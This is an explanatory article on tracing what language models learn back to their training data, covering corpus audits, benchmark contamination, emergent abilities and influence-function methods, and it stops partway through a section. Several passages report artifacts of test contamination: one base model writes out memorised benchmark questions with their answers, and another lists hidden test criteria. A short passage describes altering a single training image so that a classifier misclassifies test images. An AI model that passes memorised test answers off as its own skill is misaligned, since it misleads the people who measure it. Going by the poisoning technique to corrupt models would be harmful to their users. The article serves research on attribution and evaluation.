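# Tracing what AI models have learned to its sources in their training data

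## How training produces abilities that nobody wrote down

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer systems that generate text. Programmers train a model on a very large body of text, the training corpus, instead of writing down what it should know or how it should answer. From this text the model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic, programming and ways of talking to people. It also learns some things that are unwelcome or just odd, and developers want to know where these came from so that they can fix them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that users in law and medicine may need to know both whether an answer is correct and what the model drew it from.

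The question is hard because training leaves behind a working model and no account of what each text contributed to it.

### What training changes

A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. When a user types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the parameters in many steps. The intermediate results are the model's internal activity. They change with the text, while the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. The last step produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

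Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to the token that really does come next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct token), averaged over the text

If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The training program then computes, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

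new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient over a batch of text

Averaging causes much of the difficulty. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published their data and training recipe in full, as described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The smaller model has 7 billion parameters. It was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, with one update per batch, which works out at well over a million updates. Each batch holds roughly 500 passages of 8,192 tokens. A cookery page, a Python tutorial and a forum argument may all contribute to the same average, and only the average reaches the parameters. The next update then changes the same parameters again.

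At the end of training, the developers have the parameters, usually some intermediate copies of them, and a log of how the loss fell. None of this shows which passage changed which parameter.

The loss is a good overall measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use it to compare their models, and published OpenAI's figures as a start. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined those figures, which cover 13 models tested on code that OpenAI had held out of training. Since early 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, so the models now predict that code much better than they used to. These figures do not show which texts brought the improvement, or even whether new texts did, since better algorithms and more computing power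 also lower the loss.

### The three stages

Web pages make up about 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, academic documents 14%, and computer code 7%. Most of the rest is mathematical web pages and encyclopaedias. Nearly all of the corpus is ordinary text that people wrote for other people.

Training a model to predict text can produce abilities that no programmer supplied. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and starts on a worked solution. To continue the solution correctly, a model needs some procedure for multiplying long numbers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over many such documents, and parameters that carry out something like multiplication achieve a lower loss than those that do not.

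Mid-training comes next and uses a smaller, more selected body of data. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and the field has no agreed definition of it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes mid-training as shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows, with code, mathematics and instructions mixed into general text. Developers use it to strengthen chosen abilities. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents among them.

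Mid-training can have a large effect. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of what the model had already processed, and the smaller model's average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The two scores do not show how much of the model's mathematical ability came from mid-training and how much came from the trillions of tokens before it.

Ettinger and colleagues ran trials to measure what a candidate dataset contributes. They continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Quiz questions that another model had rewritten from Reddit threads added 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. This is evidence that the quiz questions caused the gain, but it applies to the 5 billion tokens as a whole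 and doesn't show the effect of any single thread.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. For the smaller of the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before answering, post-training began with about 2.27 million example answers, which the model learned to reproduce. Preference training came next, on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Ettinger and colleagues report that their model got worse when they trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a model from another developer, but improved when they paired such answers with even poorer ones and trained it on the contrast. The model learned from the difference between two texts, so neither text alone is a satisfactory source for what it learned.

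The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. The attempts that change the model's parameters in this step were not in any corpus when training began.

Through all these stages the procedure stays much the same. The program computes a gradient, takes a small step and overwrites the old parameters.

### How a behaviour works and where it came from

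In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts AI models with ordinary software such as a video game. If a character in the game speaks a line of dialogue, a person programmed that line in. Another programmer can find it in the code and, in a well-kept project, can also find out who added it and when. AI models, in a phrase Amodei borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose conditions such as the data and the training method, and the model's internal machinery forms without anyone designing it.

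A trained model needs separate explanations of how it produces a behaviour and where that behaviour came from, whereas finding the responsible line of code in a program more or less explains both.

An explanation by mechanism describes what happens inside the model now. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activates an internal representation of Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". An explanation by origin would name the texts, or the training stage, that made the model work this way. A researcher could understand the mechanism fully without knowing which atlases, quizzes or news stories produced it. Likewise, a researcher could have a list of influential web pages without knowing whether the model combines two facts or has memorised one sentence.

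### Four meanings of "source"

The question of where a model's behavior came from is also ambiguous. Suppose an assistant keeps telling upset users "your feelings are valid", although nobody at the company asked for this, and a researcher tries to find the source.

One way to trace an answer is to search the corpus for its words. They would very likely turn up in advice columns, self-help books and thousands of forum replies. Worledge and colleagues define this test as a function that returns 1 if the words of the answer occur word for word in a document and 0 otherwise. A match proves that the data contained the phrase, but not that the document affected the answer. A model can also put familiar words together in an order that never appeared in its training data.

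A counsellor who had to defend the assistant's remark would look for evidence, such as a handbook that explains why an upset person's feelings deserve acknowledgement. A footnote cites a source in this sense. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and they note that the supporting document need not have been in the training data.

Part of the training data caused the habit if a model trained without that part would not have the habit. Worledge and colleagues call the search for training data that influenced an output contributive attribution. In the invented case, the cause might be a few thousand example answers by writers who liked to open warmly, hardly any of whom used the exact phrase. *ContextCite* (2024) makes the same distinction between cause and support for documents that a user gives a model. In its example, the model misreads a passage, and the passage causes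 a statement that nothing in the documents supports.

Finally, training data may merely bring out something the model learned earlier. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic likewise describes post-training as tweaking how this character responds. On this account, the pretraining data included many sympathetic listeners, in novels and on forums, and preference training made one of them the default. The habit might well disappear without the preference data, so that data would count as a cause, even though the model would have learned both the phrase and the manner in pretraining.

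How often this happens is an open question. As evidence for their account, Marks and colleagues note that assistants express frustration or distress even though, as far as they know, nothing in the post-training of Anthropic's Claude models directly rewards it. They also report that many internal representations survive post-training largely intact. They concede that some representations are new, and that current tools may detect the reused ones more easily, which would bias the evidence towards their account. Developers also shape an assistant's manner on purpose. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how they remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the data, and adds that little public research on the practice existed as of mid-2026.

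Much of the disagreement about tracing comes from confusing these four meanings. One researcher might find the phrase in 40,000 forum posts, while another finds that the habit disappears without a certain batch of preference data. Each might claim to have found the source, and both findings can be correct.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI explains that most faults show up in a test score or a training metric and can be traced to a specific change, but this one developed gradually. The first real clue was that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2%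 of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI searched the example answers for a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many that contained the words. It attributes the spread to a loop in which rewarded outputs of one model become example answers for training.

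The reward seems to have started the habit, and the example answers, which contained the words, probably reinforced it. The word "goblin" and the ability to make metaphors must come from pretraining, since the reward could only favour outputs that the model already produced occasionally. The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong, but it falls short of a full causal test. OpenAI describes no training run that removed only the reward, and its fix removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data at the same time.

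### Five views on how to trace a behaviour

Researchers disagree about the best way to find such origins. Some hold that one can calculate how much each training text contributed to a behaviour, for instance with influence functions, formulas that estimate what would change if a text were missing, without retraining the model. Others want developers to publish the whole corpus in searchable form so that anyone can look up what went into the model. A third group expects to find the explanation inside the model, in features, the parts of its internal activity that respond to recognisable concepts, and in the connections between them. Researchers can also use those internals to analyse the corpus and estimate what it would teach a model. Some researchers argue that at large scale most outputs have no single source, because so many texts contribute that none makes a noticeable difference by itself.

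## Why a huge, unsorted body of text hides where an ability came from

### Nobody has read the corpus

The first obstacle to tracing an ability to its source in the training text is the amount of text. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. Developers select most of this text with automatic filters, and they know its contents mainly from statistics and small samples.

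*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first audits of such a corpus. It covered C4, which Google researchers had made from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used automatic rules to remove very short pages, pages that did not look like English and pages with any word from a list of obscenities, which left about 156 billion tokens.

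Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website. Some of its patents are machine translations from languages such as Japanese, and some are scans of old paper documents that contain scanning errors. US military websites supplied 34 million tokens. The list of obscenities used to filter the text also removed, presumably unintentionally, a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people.

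Dodge and colleagues also tried to trace a bias to its source. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on C4-trained parameters, 294,000 questions such as "Who was a bad driver?", each offering a choice between people from two ethnic groups. The model's answers were biased in favour of Jewish people and against Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This is consistent with the bias coming from the corpus, but it is only a correlation.

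More recent audits often start from a specific suspicion. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 of these pages in 2025, but only one ended up in FineWeb, a large public corpus. By contrast, 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds faulty programs to crawlers, passed a reconstruction of the filters behind StarCoder2, a code model, although 66.5% of the audited samples had defects. Such filters check whether text looks right, so they can miss broken code.

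A model's vocabulary also gives clues about its training data. The program that builds the vocabulary merges strings of characters that often occur together, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the text the program processed. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography, as *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) recounts. Outsiders thus learned something about data OpenAI had not published, though a vocabulary may be built from different text than the model is trained on.

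All these auditors found mostly what they had thought to look for. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by giving an AI agent the Slovak part of a web corpus. The agent is not told to look for any particular fault, and it must support each fault it reports with evidence that a computer can check.

### A rare ingredient can matter

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate even though its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations that had got into its 780 billion training tokens by accident. One program labelled the language of each word and picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. Another compared the sentences in each passage and paired those with nearly the same meaning.

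Only 0.34% of all passages contained a translated sentence, but those passages held more than 30 million sentence pairs. Someone who read 1,000 random passages would find translations in three or four and might well dismiss them as unimportant.

To see whether the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them, substituting other bilingual text to keep the total amount the same. They tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation. The translated passages made up 0.5% of the training examples. Without them, the score of a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while that of a model with 8 billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

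So a tiny, accidental part of the corpus accounted for more than half of the small model's score, while the larger model's score came mostly from other text. The larger model still reached 17.3 when trained almost entirely on English. Briakou and colleagues suspect that it used stray foreign sentences their filter had missed, and similarities between languages written in the Latin alphabet. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one, so the comparison between sizes is rough.

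Retraining the full PaLM in this way would have been far more expensive. Briakou and colleagues instead looked at how the accidental translations were laid out, and found that many had labels in the language itself, such as "Français:" where a researcher would normally write "French:". Using these labels in requests to PaLM improved its translations out of English by about 14 points on another 100-point scale. Much of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often. The labels affected how PaLM responded, but this doesn't show how much of its skill at translating came from those passages.

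### A good score may come from memory

Looking for the source of an ability makes little sense before checking that the model has it. Developers usually check with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks are on the web, so their questions and answers can end up in the corpus, and a model may then answer from memory.

The share of benchmark test data that leaks into training text varies widely. In C4, Dodge and colleagues found between 2% and 54% of the test inputs they looked for, depending on the benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search of four corpora for 13-word runs shared with 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched.

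Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but they can sometimes get the model to write out what it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have not yet gone through post-training, five solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the official solutions and even the misspelling "examble", and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

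The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The recalculated score is harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for instance, fell from 100 to 3.7, and its real programming ability is surely better than that. The original and recalculated scores give an upper and a lower limit on a model's real ability, and for ERNIE on HumanEval those limits span almost the whole scale.

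Test material can also enter during post-training. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, the model included four vocal ranges that were in the task's hidden tests but not in the actual instructions. Music textbooks also give such ranges, so their appearance is weaker evidence than a copied misspelling.

An experiment can separate memory from skill more cleanly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added the test questions of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to a pretraining corpus. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, from none to 3,162. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the models did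 no better than models that had never seen the test. As far as this test could detect, the models had memorized the answers without getting better at mathematics.

The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without help. A bigger model might learn some real mathematics from the same copies. The experiment also showed that text can influence a model without noticeably raising its score. A single copy of the test lowered the models' loss on it, but their scores stayed near zero.

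### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. In their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. On the academic test MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If an ability does appear suddenly, researchers have no gradual improvement to connect with particular texts.

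In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then for an answer of *L* tokens:

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

The same formula applies to a task with ten steps that must all be right:

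| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.80 on each step has improved a lot, but its score on the whole task only rises to 0.11. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 takes that score to 0.60. Someone who saw only the whole-task scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

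Errors are not really independent, but the predictions held up well on GPT-3's arithmetic. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on complete answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

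Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo addressed some of these cases too, showing that the jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used a score based on the probability the model gave to the correct option.

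Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real but depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. At some model sizes, the runs split into those that could do the longer sums and those that could not, with few in between. The split remained when they measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have produced it. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, even where training one model at each size would have shown a sudden jump.

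Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the Pythia models during training, with ten runs for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. The timing of the rise differed between runs. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the rise, most of the ability appeared.

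The largest model in that experiment had 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how far the result applies to today's large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

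Chance makes tracing harder. If one training run produces an ability and another run on the same corpus does not, the documents alone can't explain the difference. A sudden improvement also doesn't mean that the model learned the ability from the text it was processing at that moment, since earlier text may have prepared the change.

### Text written by other models

Dodge and colleagues expected machine-written text to take up a growing share of web corpora, and it has. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-writing detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 33% for pages only in English and about 6%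 for pages on US government and university domains.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for the texts it missed, which probably explains part of the difference. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, they found signs of AI writing in over a third. However, the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random sample of the web. The exact share is therefore uncertain, and filtering may raise or lower it in a finished corpus.

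Developers also add model-written text on purpose. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, including text that other models had rephrased on a large scale. A rephrased page has at least two origins: the person who wrote it and the model that reworded it, which can pass on its own traits. A search for the original wording may no longer find the page.

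According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of the Motif 3 model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from a collection released by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the full corpus includes a substantial amount of synthetic questions and answers. If a researcher traced one of the model's habits to a synthetic answer, they would then have to search the training data of the model that wrote it to learn where the habit came from. That model's developer may never have published the data.

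## The view that influence on a behaviour can be calculated

Researchers could test whether a text caused a behaviour by retraining the model without it, but for a large model each test takes about as much computation as the original training. Influence functions use the trained model to estimate the result without retraining.

The case for influence scores is strong. Unlike an audit of the corpus or a search for the words of an answer, they require no guess about what the source looks like. Researchers can compute them for any behaviour they can express as a number, such as the probability of a particular reply. A score predicts how much that number would change if the training data changed, so researchers can test the prediction by retraining the model.

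### From retraining to a formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s. They wanted to estimate the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's behaviour when someone retrains it without one example. Measuring this directly for every passage in a corpus of 365 million would take 365 million training runs.

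The formula comes from changing an example's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Let L(z) stand for the loss on example z and ∇L(z) for the gradient of that loss. Training minimises the average loss over n examples. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the gradients of all the examples cancel out:

average of ∇L over all n examples = 0

Now give example z a small extra weight ε. This adds a pull of ε∇L(z), and the parameters have to shift by some amount Δ before everything balances again. A shift of Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. At the new balance:

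HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

shift in the parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is a first-order estimate that leaves out the terms in which ε multiplies Δ, which are very small when one example is a tiny part of the data.

The researcher also needs a query, meaning the behaviour to explain, for instance the answer "Bamako" to a question about the capital of Mali. The gradient of the query's loss shows how that loss responds to any small shift in the parameters. Multiplying it by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the influence of z on the query:

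change in the query's loss without z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, the answer would become less likely without z, so z supported it. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they describe adding weight to z.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for x is θ − x, so the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. According to the formula, removing the 6 shifts the parameter by −3/3 = −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5.

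The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because a third of the data is a lot to remove. If the 6 were one of 100 numbers with the same mean, the estimated shift would be −0.0300 and the true shift −0.0303.

Suppose the query is how well this model predicts the number 2. The query's gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so with 100 numbers the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the query's loss by 1 × (−0.0300) = −0.0300. The actual change is −0.0298. The loss falls, so the 6 had been making this prediction worse.

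With more than one parameter, the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, and together these entries describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would worsen the model's predictions on many other texts, the loss curves steeply in that direction, and one text can hardly shift the model that way. Where the curvature is 100, a given gradient moves the model only a hundredth as far as where the curvature is 1. A page about an obscure village may therefore have a large influence on the model's answers about that village, because little else in the corpus constrains those answers.

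### Early evidence that the formula works

Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a simple classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, so they also tested a small neural network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.

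One of Koh and Liang's examples shows why the method appeals to people who repair models. They used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, and the resulting model made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang took one wrongly classified child and calculated the influence of every training record, the records of the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

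They also used a version of the formula to change a model's predictions deliberately. From a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, they picked one image, altered it too slightly for a person to notice, and retrained the last layer of a classifier. They did this separately for each of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and it then misclassified 335 of them. This result would be very unlikely if the method found only superficial resemblances.

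### Why large models need shortcuts

The exact calculation is impossible for a large language model. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

The mathematics also fails for large networks. Their loss has no single lowest point, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. The loss may then be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse undefined or misleading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by using a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and by adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

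With these repairs, the score now estimates how the finished model would change if it had to fit one text better while staying close to its present parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues warn that the score probably misses cases in which a text helped to reorganise the model's internals during training.

Researchers can reduce the computation without losing accuracy. The formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with the query's gradient, so they can compute this product once per query and then multiply it by the gradient of each training text. Koh and Liang approximated the product by repeated small corrections. For large models this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

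The simplest approximation drops the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call it GradSim. One training step on text z moves the parameters against ∇L(z), which changes the query's loss by roughly:

−(step size) × ∇L(query)ᵀ ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point the same way, learning from the text also improves the answer. Most versions compare only the directions of the gradients, because otherwise texts with very large gradients would rank highest for every query. GradSim ignores resistance from the rest of the corpus. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues found in controlled tests of GradSim and two more elaborate methods that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average.

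**K-FAC** keeps an approximate Hessian. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has a smaller table of its own. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the activity of the input multiplied by the gradient at the output. K-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, so it can replace the layer's table with two small ones, which record how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 17 million each. Inverting the two small tables gives the inverse of the large one.

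**EK-FAC** corrects part of the error this introduces. It keeps the directions determined by the two small tables, but measures the curvature along each direction from the data instead of using the tables' estimate. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and far faster.

The method still has to compute a gradient for every training text. Grosse and colleagues handled dozens of queries at once so that they could use each training gradient for all of them, and for some searches they first picked out texts that shared words with the query. That filter gives up part of the method's advantage, since it discards texts that influenced the model but share no words with the query.

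**TrackStar**, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed at Google DeepMind, compresses each gradient so that researchers can store it and use it for every later query. It turns the gradient of a text z into a much shorter list of numbers:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

The calculation first divides each entry of the gradient by √V, its typical size, so that a few parameters with huge gradients do not dominate. The training program estimates V during training. P is a random matrix that compresses the gradient's billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R records how the compressed gradients vary together and stands in for the Hessian. Its power is −1/2 because the query and the training text each receive half of the correction. The influence score is the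 cosine of the angle between G(query) and G(z), so the length of a gradient has no effect.

Chang and colleagues calculate R partly from the queries. If every query has the form "X is located in the following country", their gradients have much in common that is unrelated to X. Including the queries in R reduces the weight of this shared part, so fewer texts rank high merely because they resemble the wording of the question.

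Other methods need even less computation. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a small text-comparison model to reproduce the rankings gradient similarity gives for a model with 4 billion parameters. The small model scored texts 35 times faster than the best gradient method tried in the paper, but its accuracy dropped sharply on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

### Following the whole training run

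All of these methods use only the finished model, so they can't account for when a text appeared during training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. The standard formula assumes that the final parameters are the best possible for both datasets together, but the second stage may have undone part of the first. Chatbots are trained in several such stages, so the objection applies to them.

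The alternative, which researchers call unrolling, is to treat training as a chain of updates and calculate how giving a text slightly more weight would have affected every later update, through to the final model. In its basic form, unrolling requires the model's parameters after every update, and even the smaller Olmo 3 model went through more than a million updates in pretraining. SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and the curvature behave the same way throughout each one. In their experiments, it needed only six saved copies of the model and predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models trained in several stages.

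*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly through the whole training run. The program starts from the finished model and works backwards through the updates, computing how much each text in an update's batch affected the model's result on the query. A text's influence is the sum of these effects. To save memory, the program stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest as needed.

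MAGIC also handles chance differences between training runs in an unusual way. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, and ask what the same run would have produced without some of the texts.

To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in the loss with the predicted one, repeating this for many random subsets. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing. These results are probably the best evidence that influence can be calculated. They also suggest that earlier methods did poorly because of their approximations, and that the effect of a small change in the data is quite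 predictable.

Calculating influence this exactly takes three to five times as much computation per query as the training run being explained. The training must also be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the weight of a text never has an erratic effect, and developers may have to adjust their procedure to achieve this. The predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to the 20% they tried. In the Gemma experiment, MAGIC covered only the fine-tuning, which changed only a small set of added parameters.

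A newer study has reduced the cost for people with many queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the fact that one backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single one. They choose the mixtures carefully and estimate the separate influences from the results. The savings come with a large loss of accuracy, as their figures for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed show:

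| Backward passes | Correlation, image classifier | Correlation, language model with 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC, one per query) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Tracing a single answer through the full pretraining of a large model in this way would still take several times as much computation as the pretraining did. For now, researchers studying pretraining at that scale have to use the rougher methods.

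### Influential texts become more abstract in larger models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to calculate influence for large language models. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model previously studied in this way had 300 million.

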